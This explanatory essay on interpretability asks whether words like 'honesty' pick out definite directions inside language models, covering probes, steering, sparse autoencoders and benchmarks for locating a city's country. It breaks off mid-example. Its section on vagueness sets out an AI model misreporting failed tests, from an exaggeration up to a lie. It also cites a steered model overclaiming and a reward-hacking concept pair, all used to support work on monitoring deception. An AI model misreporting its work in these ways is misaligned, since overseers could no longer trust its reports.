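# Do vague concept descriptions pick out determinate structures inside AI models?

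## Concept words and the internal states of models

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models work inside. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well, and developers do not know in advance what those numbers will end up doing. One way to find out is to start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this concept-based interpretability in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It appeals to people concerned with safety because they would like to watch for deception in a model, or reduce it, without reading every output.

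Suppose such an overseer asks for "the honesty feature". Some methods now accept a description about that short. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) begin with one sentence about a concept and its opposite. They have language models write 2,000 stories that illustrate the two, then compute a direction (a term explained below) from the internal states that the stories produce in the model under study. They did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, at about 48 cents a pair. One pair was intellectual honesty about limits versus overclaiming. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for reasons to prefer it over its rivals. When the researchers pushed the model towards overclaiming, its reply included the words "I am the ultimate genius". When they pushed it the other way, it offered to share what it knew about its own capabilities and limitations.

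The overseer supplies a concept description, the words that name what to look for. The method returns a candidate realizer, an internal structure that is supposed to count as the model's version of that concept. We then need to know what makes this structure the right one. It is not obvious that every description has a realizer, or that any description has exactly one.

### Activations, directions and tests

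A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a model of ordinary size, and passes the lists through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer for one token.

An activation is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line through that space. A subspace combines several directions, as a tabletop contains every line you could draw on it.

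In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, the honesty direction might be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. An activation's score against v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An honest sentence with activation (2, 1, −1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0, and a deceptive sentence with activation (−1, 0.5, 3) scores −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the same calculation to activations from layer 20 of a model to measure how strongly a response expresses a trait.

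A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept's label from activations. A linear probe is a score like this one plus a cut-off. To evaluate a score without choosing a cut-off, researchers often report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. If three honest sentences score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and three deceptive ones score 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, the honest sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1, a random one gives 0.5 on average, and a reversed one gives 0.

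Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Adding 2v to the deceptive activation gives (0.2, 2.1, 3), which now scores 1.8. An interchange intervention takes its value from a second input instead. Run the model on the honest sentence and note the score, 2.0. Then run it on the deceptive sentence, shift the activation along v until it has that same score, and leave everything else alone:

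h′ = h_deceptive + (v·h_honest − v·h_deceptive) v = (0.32, 2.26, 3)

If the model uses v to represent honesty, its output should now change as though only the information about honesty had come from the honest sentence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for swapping a whole subspace.

A successful probe is much weaker evidence than a successful intervention. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers can train accurate probes on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to suggest where to look. An activation can contain information that an outside observer can extract but the model's later layers don't use.

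### The linear representation hypothesis

Searching for a single direction makes sense only if the concept lies along one. Under the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also complain, with some justice, that much of this work assumes the hypothesis is true when it should be treated as something to test.

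The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, is false. Several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. The weak version requires only that some features have directions. It is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim is testable only once it names a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

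Their best illustration is OthelloGPT, a small model that earlier researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. With the same board and network, probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only "black" and "white" might well have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

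The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. If someone doubles the first number in every activation of the toy model and adjusts the later layers to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same. But a steering vector now needs its first entry doubled to have the same effect as before, while a probe needs its first entry halved to give the same scores. Steering vectors and probes are both lists of three numbers here, but they change in different ways when the model is rewritten, so there is no general reason to expect the direction that best detects honesty to be the one that best produces it.

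A model probably has room for separate directions for candour, accuracy, tact and a dozen other concepts close to honesty. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that they can be read linearly, and proves that even if both hold, the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

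### Three steps from word to structure

Getting from "honesty" to a direction takes three steps, and each can go wrong independently of the others.

Choosing which property a word refers to determines what the overseer is asking about. Researchers have used "gender" for different concepts. Lee and colleagues point to one study of whether "king" turns into "queen" and another of biased assumptions about nurses. "Honesty" might likewise cover speakers who say what they believe, or only speakers who also volunteer what the listener needs to know. If the overseer applies an excellent method to the wrong property, the result may be accurate but won't answer the intended question.

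To turn a property into labelled examples, a person or program must sort texts into those that have the property and those that lack it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that this works only for concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to produce good data. A good definition still leaves open what to contrast the concept with. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) sets out the options for positive sentiment. Researchers could contrast "I found the film wonderfully engaging" with a sentence that calls the film painfully dull, a neutral report of watching it in the evening, or a statement of having no strong feelings about it. Each contrast isolates something slightly different. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat a direction as defined by a concept together with its opposite. On their account, a request for "the honesty feature" is incomplete until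 the overseer specifies what to contrast honesty with.

The kind of example matters too. Scherbakov and colleagues use stories, many of them about characters who have the trait, whereas *PERSONA* (2026) compares responses in which the model itself expresses a trait with responses in which it suppresses that trait. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) records the activation when a user asks the model to talk about a single word, then subtracts the average for 100 other words, so it needs no sorted examples. One of the words is "secrecy", but a request to talk about secrecy is not itself secretive, so a direction for the topic may not capture the behaviour.

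To get from examples to internal structure, a procedure searches the activations for whatever separates the two piles of examples. It may find a different property that tends to occur alongside the intended one. If the deceptive stories are also the tense ones, tension will separate the piles about as well as deception does. Scherbakov and colleagues guard against this by having the generator write both stories of a pair from a shared setup, which should remove differences of topic and scene. Differences of mood are harder to remove because deception itself tends to affect a story's mood.

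### Vagueness and its neighbours

When an answer to the overseer seems unsatisfactory, it is tempting to blame the vagueness of the word. Sometimes that is correct. A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Take an AI assistant that has run 200 software tests, of which 20 failed, and a user who asks how it went. The assistant could give any of these replies:

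- "180 passed and 20 failed" (an honest answer)
- "Practically all of them passed" (a slight exaggeration)
- "I ran the tests and 180 passed" (a misleading omission)
- "All 200 passed" (a lie)

Nearly everyone will call the full count honest and the claim about all 200 dishonest. The exaggeration and the omission are harder to classify. Suppose the reply stays "practically all of them passed" while the number of failures rises one at a time. A single extra failure never seems to turn an honest reply into a dishonest one, yet by 100 failures the reply is plainly dishonest. Philosophers call this pattern a sorites. In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) constructs one for lying, on a scale of how true the speaker thinks a statement is, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). If a statement at 0.5 counts as a lie, it is hard to deny that one at 0.51 does, then one at 0.52, and so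 on until every statement is a lie.

The omission raises a different difficulty because the reply is true as far as it goes. Philosophers commonly classify such replies as misleading, not as lies. Their stock example is Saint Athanasius, who told pursuers who didn't recognise him that Athanasius was not far away. But in the three experiments of *How the truth can make a great lie*, ordinary speakers counted true statements with misleading implications as lies. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a vague word can leave open both where a threshold lies and which qualities count towards it, and "honest" seems to leave both open.

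The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better test would settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. The distinction matters to an overseer whose probe gives a middling score to "practically all of them passed", because a better probe will help only if the case is relative.

An ambiguous word has several separate meanings, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by declaring which one was intended. "Child", for example, can mean anyone's offspring or a young person. "Feature" is ambiguous too. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which interpretability researchers use it sometimes for a property in the world, such as fur, and sometimes for the structure in the network that detects fur. Vagueness is harder to remove by declaration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes,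 nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits several answers, one of which may still be correct. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes an image network with a unit that seems to detect planes but may instead detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which appear in the same photographs. Räz presents this as a version of the indeterminacy of reference. That seems too pessimistic, because a photograph of a matt-painted plane, or of a shiny tube that is not a plane, would help to separate the two hypotheses. Räz also recommends combining independent methods to make detection more reliable.

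Indeterminacy of reference would remain after all such tests, because no fact determines which candidate the word stands for. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that "same person" might mean "same body" or "same memories", and that past usage fits both, since speakers have never met a case where the two give different answers. Similarly, even if an overseer knew everything about two directions in a model, one that detects honesty best and one that produces it best, there might be no answer as to which is *the* honesty feature, because nothing in how people use "honesty" favors either one. One should be slow to reach this verdict, though, because some questions that sound unanswerable do have answers. For example, an anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs.

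Estimation error is the most ordinary of the five. It comes from having too little data, and more data reduces it. Scherbakov and colleagues measured it with the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories per side had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Directions computed from the two halves of the full set of 1,000 stories per side had a cosine of at least 0.994. With enough data, then, the recipe produces a stable direction, though a different opposite might have produced a different one. Even the eight-story directions sorted unseen stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, so quite different directions can pass the same test.

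Some sources draw these distinctions differently. *Vague, So Untrue* treats vagueness as a kind of semantic indeterminacy, much like ambiguity, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes it as a form of ambiguity whose precise readings lie close together. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. For example, adding more stories will reduce estimation error but won't settle a borderline case.

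A vague word can also correspond to a precise structure inside the model. "Tall" is vague, but a model could represent height to the centimetre. Similarly, a model might compute the exact gap between what a reply leads the user to believe and what the model's other answers imply, and that quantity might be the only serious candidate for "honesty". Every reply about the 200 tests would then have a definite score, but the overseer would still have to choose the score at which to raise an alarm, partly by weighing the harm of false alarms against that of missed lies. Conversely, "day of the week" has almost no borderline cases, but a model could represent the day in one subspace when it processes a date and in another when it writes one.

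## How a description is turned into a direction

Researchers usually get a direction for a named concept by collecting texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite, averaging the model's activations for each collection, and subtracting one average from the other. They call the result a difference of means. The choice of texts almost entirely determines what the direction will track.

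Scherbakov and colleagues automated most of that choice, so their method is a good one to follow from beginning to end. A person names a concept and its opposite and adds a sentence or two to fix the contrast. People contribute nothing else to a pair, and language models helped them draft this part. One pair is "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", which means collecting the reward for a task without really doing it. The accompanying text describes one agent who works earnestly towards the objective and another who exploits the reward system for credit.

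Two language models then write the stories. The prompts vary the language (five), the genre (ten, including diaries, news reports and fables) and the opening situation (ten for each combination). Each side of a pair therefore has 5 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 1,000 stories. The 1,036 pairs, which the researchers grouped into 148 classes, have 2,072,000 stories in total.

Next, the researchers run every story through the model they want to study and record the activations at one layer. They drop the first 50 tokens of each story, presumably because an opening seldom reveals which way the story will go, and average the rest, so that each story becomes one list of numbers. Averaging the lists for all the stories on a side gives μ_concept or μ_opposite, and the direction is

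v = μ_concept − μ_opposite

The formula uses only averages, so v compares the typical honest story with the typical deceptive one. Scherbakov and colleagues computed v at every layer of six models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

### Why the opposite belongs to the concept

Using the formula requires choosing what to subtract. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose earlier work on emotions inspired the story method, subtracted the average of all the other emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most of the other emotions are unpleasant, so a direction for "calm" obtained this way mainly tracks whether an emotion is pleasant.

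Suppose a model represents each emotion by two numbers, pleasantness and arousal, with calm at (1, −1) and anxiety at (−1, 1). Calm minus anxiety is (2, −2), which gives the two numbers equal weight. If we instead subtract the average of anxiety, anger at (−1, 1), sadness at (−1, −1) and loneliness at (−1, −1), which is (−1, 0), the direction becomes (2, −1), which gives pleasantness twice the weight of arousal. Adding joy, at (1, 1), to the average changes the direction to (1.6, −1.2), although calm is still at (1, −1).

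This is why Scherbakov and colleagues treat the concept and its opposite as one unit. Naming the opposite fixes the comparison and lets the generator write both stories from a shared setup, so the characters and scene largely cancel in the subtraction.

The argument is a convincing reason to name an opposite, but the overseer still has to choose which one. The collection has 19 pairs in its class for truthfulness and deception, and another seven in a class that contrasts flattery with candour. An overseer who searches it for "honesty" therefore has about two dozen directions to choose from, and must decide which kind of dishonesty they are worried about.

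### How many stories a direction needs

Directions from separate samples of eight stories per side already sort unseen stories well, even though their cosine with one another is below 0.5. Each of these directions can be modeled as a common direction plus a random error. In thousands of dimensions, two random errors are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between two estimates is roughly the square of the cosine between either estimate and the common direction. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.45 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.67 with the common direction, which can be enough to tell the two kinds of story apart.

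With 128 stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues report high scores on both measures, with a median AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997 and a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. However, concepts differ greatly. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and egoism against altruism were among the slowest 5 per cent of pairs to settle in every model for which they tested this. The best simple predictor of slowness was the similarity of the two sides' vocabulary. That makes sense for lying, since a lie and an honest statement can use the same words.

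Adding more stories reduces only random error. The researchers also compared directions from one generator's stories with directions from the other's. The median cosine was about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Directions from random halves of the full collection, which contain just as many stories, were only about 6 degrees apart. The difference between generators therefore comes from how each one writes about the concepts, and more stories from the same two models would not remove it. A test of accuracy would not reveal it either, because a direction from one generator's stories sorted the other's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993.

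How the researchers present a story to the model has a smaller effect. They tried five formats, such as the bare story or the story as the assistant's reply, and the average cosine between the resulting directions in Qwen3-8B was between 0.92 and 0.97. The directions for concepts such as comforting versus tormenting barely changed. The directions that changed most were for concepts about how a response is produced and presented. One of these concepts is "calibrated certainty" versus "false precision", and calibrated certainty is close to what many people want from an honest assistant.

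### Stable directions that track the wrong thing

Checking whether two halves of the data give the same direction is a form of split-half reliability, which psychologists have long used to assess questionnaires. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied it to sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pair containing one pleased message and one annoyed one. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They then repeatedly divided the other fifteen into two groups, computed a difference of means from each group, and took the cosine between the two results. They kept all the messages on a topic in the same group so that a shared topic could not make the two directions look more alike.

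The average cosine between the sentiment directions from the two halves of the topics was highest for English, at 0.737 to 0.870 across four models. It was 0.589 to 0.762 for Hausa and never above 0.399 for Yoruba. Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In the worst case, a small Gemma 4 model reading Yoruba, the cosine was 0.101 and a probe at the same layer was 62.5 per cent accurate. The model's activations evidently contained some information about sentiment, but anyone who took the direction from one half of the topics as "the sentiment direction" would have got an almost unrelated one from the other half.

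Each half contained only about 30 pairs, so some of the disagreement is probably estimation error that more Yoruba messages would reduce. Said and colleagues also observe that the models split Yoruba words into nearly three tokens on average, compared with just over one for English words, but they rightly decline to call this the cause with only three languages to compare.

Said and colleagues' most instructive result came from AfroLlama, a model for African languages. When they averaged over all the tokens of each Yoruba message, the directions at the best layer agreed closely, with a cosine of 0.943. But the sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separates long messages from short ones, so the procedure had reliably found message length. They caught this because they measured length, and the same check would have missed a confusion with politeness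 or dialect.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned the intended concept either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in the activations of an image network. They then collected 50 pictures without horses that the horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe with those as its positive examples and no pictures of horses. They did the same for other objects. When tested on pictures of the real objects, the new probes had an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the originals and 50 per cent for guessing. The average cosine between an original probe and its new version was 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, was 0.44.

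Some of that resemblance is an artefact of the method, because the original probe selected the new one's training pictures. Even so, the result shows that a horse detector can rely mostly on fields, fences and other things that accompany horses. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose checking whether a probe responds to the part of the picture that contains the object.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a comparable check on text. They ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by their score on each direction, kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of a pair, and marked the tokens with the strongest scores. Another language model then judged whether the marked words expressed the concept. Every direction had at least one confirmed example in every model, and nearly all had at least 16. The researchers conclude that the directions reliably identify their concepts in real text.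 This conclusion is somewhat generous, because the judge accepted a passage in only 49 to 54 per cent of the highest-scoring texts. Some of the failures must be due to rarity, since the sample may not contain 128 examples of a concept such as unsafe memory access. But the gap between near-perfect scores on synthetic stories and a success rate of roughly half on real text is wide, and the researchers warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

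### Two directions from the same labels

There can be more than one direction for honesty even if the overseer has correct labels and unlimited data, and nothing irrelevant accompanies honesty in that data.

Take a model whose activations have two numbers. Honest texts average (1, 1) and deceptive texts average (−1, −1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Statisticians record this spread in a covariance matrix, here Σ = diag(1, 4). The difference of means is

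(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

Linear discriminant analysis, a much older classification method, also starts from the difference of means but gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group:

Σ⁻¹(2, 2) = (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5)

The cosine between the two directions is (2 × 2 + 2 × 0.5) / (√8 × √4.25) ≈ 0.857, so they are about 31 degrees apart. Both directions are exact, so more data would not bring them closer.

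Each direction is best for a particular job. The second number is noisy, so a detector should rely on it less. If the activations in each group are normally distributed, scoring texts along (2, 2) gives an AUROC of 0.90, and scoring along (2, 0.5) gives 0.94. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score can beat linear discriminant analysis when the groups are normal with the same covariance.

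The argument for using the difference of means is about steering. EleutherAI, a research group, published a proof on its blog for the case where an overseer doesn't know which concept the model uses. The model may have its own version of honesty that only loosely matches the overseer's labels. The proof assumes that the model computes this version as a linear score, and that the score predicts the labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. Moving along the difference of means increases every such score, while moving in any other direction decreases at least one of them.

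In the example, suppose the model's own honesty score is −x + 2y, where x and y are the two numbers in the activation. This score matches the overseer's labels poorly, though better than chance (AUROC 0.63). Adding (2, 2) to an activation raises the score by −2 + 4 = 2, but adding (2, 0.5) changes it by −2 + 1 = −1, so an overseer who steered with the better detector would make the model less honest by the model's own measure.

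The guarantee is only that the difference of means pushes the right way, not how far it pushes. An overseer who knew the model's real score could steer more efficiently by adding a multiple of (−1, 2).

Experiments on real models broadly agree with the theory. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that differences of means classified statements about as accurately as ordinary probes, but had more influence on what the model wrote. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions between these two, using the formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much of the covariance correction to undo. In the example above, λ = 0 gives (2, 0.5), λ = 2 gives a direction proportional to (2, 1), and a very large λ gives one nearly proportional to (1, 1), the direction of the difference of means.

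They tested this family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, and this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

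Multiplying (2, 0.5) by the covariance matrix gives (2, 2), and each direction can be computed from the other. Someone who believes in a single honesty feature could reply that the two directions may be views of one structure, with the first describing how to read it and the second describing how the activations differ when it changes. I think this is right about the example, because it would be odd to call the two directions rival theories of what honesty is. But the overseer still has to ask for one of them, and the phrase "the honesty direction" could refer to either.

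The direction also depends on the layer at which it is computed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) computed differences of means for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 models. It divided each model's layers into segments around the points where a concept's positive and negative examples were furthest apart, and compared the direction at the start of the main segment with the one at its end. The average cosine between them was 0.285. Estimation error would explain very little of this difference, since repeated estimates at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.97. The late directions still captured the concept, since removing them reduced the separation between positive and negative examples by an average of 66 per cent, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. A concept may therefore have a definite direction at each layer but no single direction across the whole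 model.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

The difficulties so far come from starting with a word. An alternative is to let an algorithm divide the activations into parts without any labels, and to describe the parts afterwards. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder assigns a direction d₁, d₂, … to each entry and adds them up:

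x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions at a time. In a popular variety called TopK, the network keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers call each entry and its direction a feature, and the full set of directions a dictionary.

A feature gets its description only after it has been found. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a description of what they have in common. The model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

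The features often change when someone repeats the procedure, so they can't all be the model's own basic units. If they were, the overseer would only need to search the descriptions for "honesty", and whoever trained the autoencoder would have made no decision about opposites or examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to start training. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. With 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared, and across nine runs about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

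Some of the unshared features had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to word fragments. An overseer could therefore find a convincing "honesty" feature in one run and nothing like it in the next. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we should not assume it lists the features the model really uses.

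Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is too pessimistic. They obtained an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features in TopK autoencoders for a language model. They also cite a theorem that only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scale of its directions, if every activation is exactly a sum of at most k directions from the dictionary, no two such sums are equal, and the data are rich enough. When they built artificial data from 16 known directions with three active at a time, TopK autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.97.

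The theorem shows that uniqueness is possible in principle, but it gives little assurance about real models. Its proof uses k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. That is 940,800 examples for the artificial data, and for a dictionary with thousands of features it exceeds any conceivable dataset. Real activations also aren't exact sums of k directions. The 0.80 is an average cosine, while Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent is the share of features above a threshold, so the two results conflict less directly than they may appear to. The two papers do disagree about TopK. Song and colleagues recommend it for consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose found it more dependent on the seed than an older design.

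Later studies suggest that the settings matter a lot. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three values of k on a very small model. About 64 per cent of features recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128, and only 3 per cent at k = 256. They could also use a single run to predict which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. To their surprise, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones.

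Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones had little effect on the model's predictions, and their descriptions were more likely to concern fragments of words, which is weak evidence that a feature for a concept like honesty would be stable. Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run. That subspace therefore seems to be present in GPT-2, but the autoencoder's training determined which directions within it became features.

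The size of the dictionary changes the features as well. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features for GPT-2. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others repeated information it already contained in a different form. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training favours the larger dictionary's solution because it activates fewer features, even though "blue" and "square" seem more basic.

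Leask and colleagues found the same thing in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. They conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. An overseer might therefore find one feature for honesty in a small dictionary, but separate features for honest doctors, honest children and admissions of ignorance in a large one.

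A feature can also unexpectedly miss some of the cases that fit its description. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that responds to 95 per cent of the words beginning with S but not to the rest, because more specific features respond to those instead. A monitor for lies with similar gaps would be dangerous, because its description would not show which lies it misses.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a precondition for finding any true features, because if two runs give different answers, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement alone isn't enough, as the Yoruba direction for message length shows, so it would help to test autoencoders where the right answer is known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions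 were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally be taken as a sign of success.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped versions. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. The handicapped autoencoders reached an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well when the researchers used features to edit specific facts. A cosine of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so these features were not purely random, and training may have shaped them a good deal. But if an overseer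 finds a feature with the description "honesty" and a high interpretability score, a feature tied to a random direction could have scored nearly as high.

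## The country of a city

A city's country should be much easier to find inside a model than honesty. Nearly every city is in exactly one country, anyone can look up which, and the correct answer takes only a word or two. Researchers can therefore do more than train a probe: they can try to change the model's internal representation of the country and check whether its answers change in the right way.

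### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later work on this concept uses. It has 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, and four other kinds of entity, such as Nobel laureates and verbs. Suppose someone claims to have found the structure that represents a city's country in a model. If they copy that structure's value from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan. It should still answer "French" when asked what people in Paris speak, because otherwise they have copied more than the country.

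Each trial is an interchange intervention on two texts. The base text asks for one attribute of a city, as in "Paris is in the continent of", and the source text mentions another city, as in "Tokyo is a large city". For a structure that supposedly represents the country, the scores are:

- Cause: the percentage of country questions whose answer changes to the source city's country
- Iso (short for isolation): the percentage of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes
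- Disentangle: (Cause + Iso) / 2

Suppose the answers to 70 of 100 country questions change correctly, while the answers to 90 of 100 language questions and 80 of 100 continent questions stay the same. Then Cause is 70, Iso is 85 and Disentangle is 77.5.

Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, both scored out of 100. A method that does nothing gets 50, because its Cause is 0 and its Iso is 100. Replacing the entire activation does no better, since it changes the other answers too. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, features from a sparse autoencoder had an Iso of 91.8 for language but a Cause of only 5.0. Their average was 48.4, slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

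Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a good subspace. They pick a layer and a token, start with random directions, and run many interchange interventions. Whenever the model's answer differs from the one a correct swap would produce, the training procedure slightly adjusts the directions, but never the model itself.

The original version of DAS trains only for Cause. In Llama2-7B, it found a subspace for country with a Cause of 83.8 on cities that were not in the training data, but an Iso of only 30.1. Copying this subspace from Tokyo to Paris would usually change the country, but also many other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added Iso to the training objective, creating multi-task DAS (MDAS). Its country subspace had a Cause of 65.6 and an Iso of 82.7. The model and the concept were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the training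 objective.

Probes did much worse. A linear probe at an early layer classified 78 per cent of unseen cities correctly by country, but intervening on the subspace that such probes use gave a Cause score of 55.8 and an Iso score of 38.2, an average of 47.

### From the words to a subspace

With DAS, a person has to choose the token and train a separate subspace for each concept. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates both steps. It starts from a concept description in ordinary words, so it comes close to what an overseer would want. Its main component is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output configures another procedure, here an interchange intervention on Llama3-8B.

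In the main example, the description is "The country of a city", the base text is "Vienna is in" and the source text is "I love Paris". Without an intervention, the model should continue the base text with "Austria".

The hypernetwork first turns the description into a single list of numbers, e. It also uses the model's activations for both texts to compute e, so e depends on Vienna and Paris as well as on the description.

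Next, the hypernetwork chooses where to intervene by scoring every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving a base token alone. The model splits "Vienna" into pieces, the last of which is "nna", and the highest-scoring pair is "nna" and "Paris". During training the hypernetwork may blend several tokens, but in the final test it keeps a pair only if each token is the other's best match.

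It then builds a subspace. The system stores one set of 128 directions, R₀, in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions. A small network converts e into a vector v, and the system reflects the stored directions using a formula known as a Householder transformation:

R = R₀(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

Each row of R is one direction, and I is again the identity matrix. In two dimensions, the vector v = (1, −1) would turn a single stored direction (1, 0) into (0, 1). The 128 directions stay at right angles to one another whatever v is.

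Finally, the system carries out the interchange intervention on the chosen pair of tokens. With a subspace instead of a single direction, the formula is

h′ = h_Vienna + Rᵀ(R h_Paris − R h_Vienna)

For example, imagine activations with three numbers and a subspace with two directions, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let the Vienna activation be (2, 1, 5) and the Paris activation (−1, 4, 3). Vienna scores 2.0 and 5 on the two directions, and Paris scores 2.6 and 3. Adding the differences, 0.6 and −2, along their directions gives

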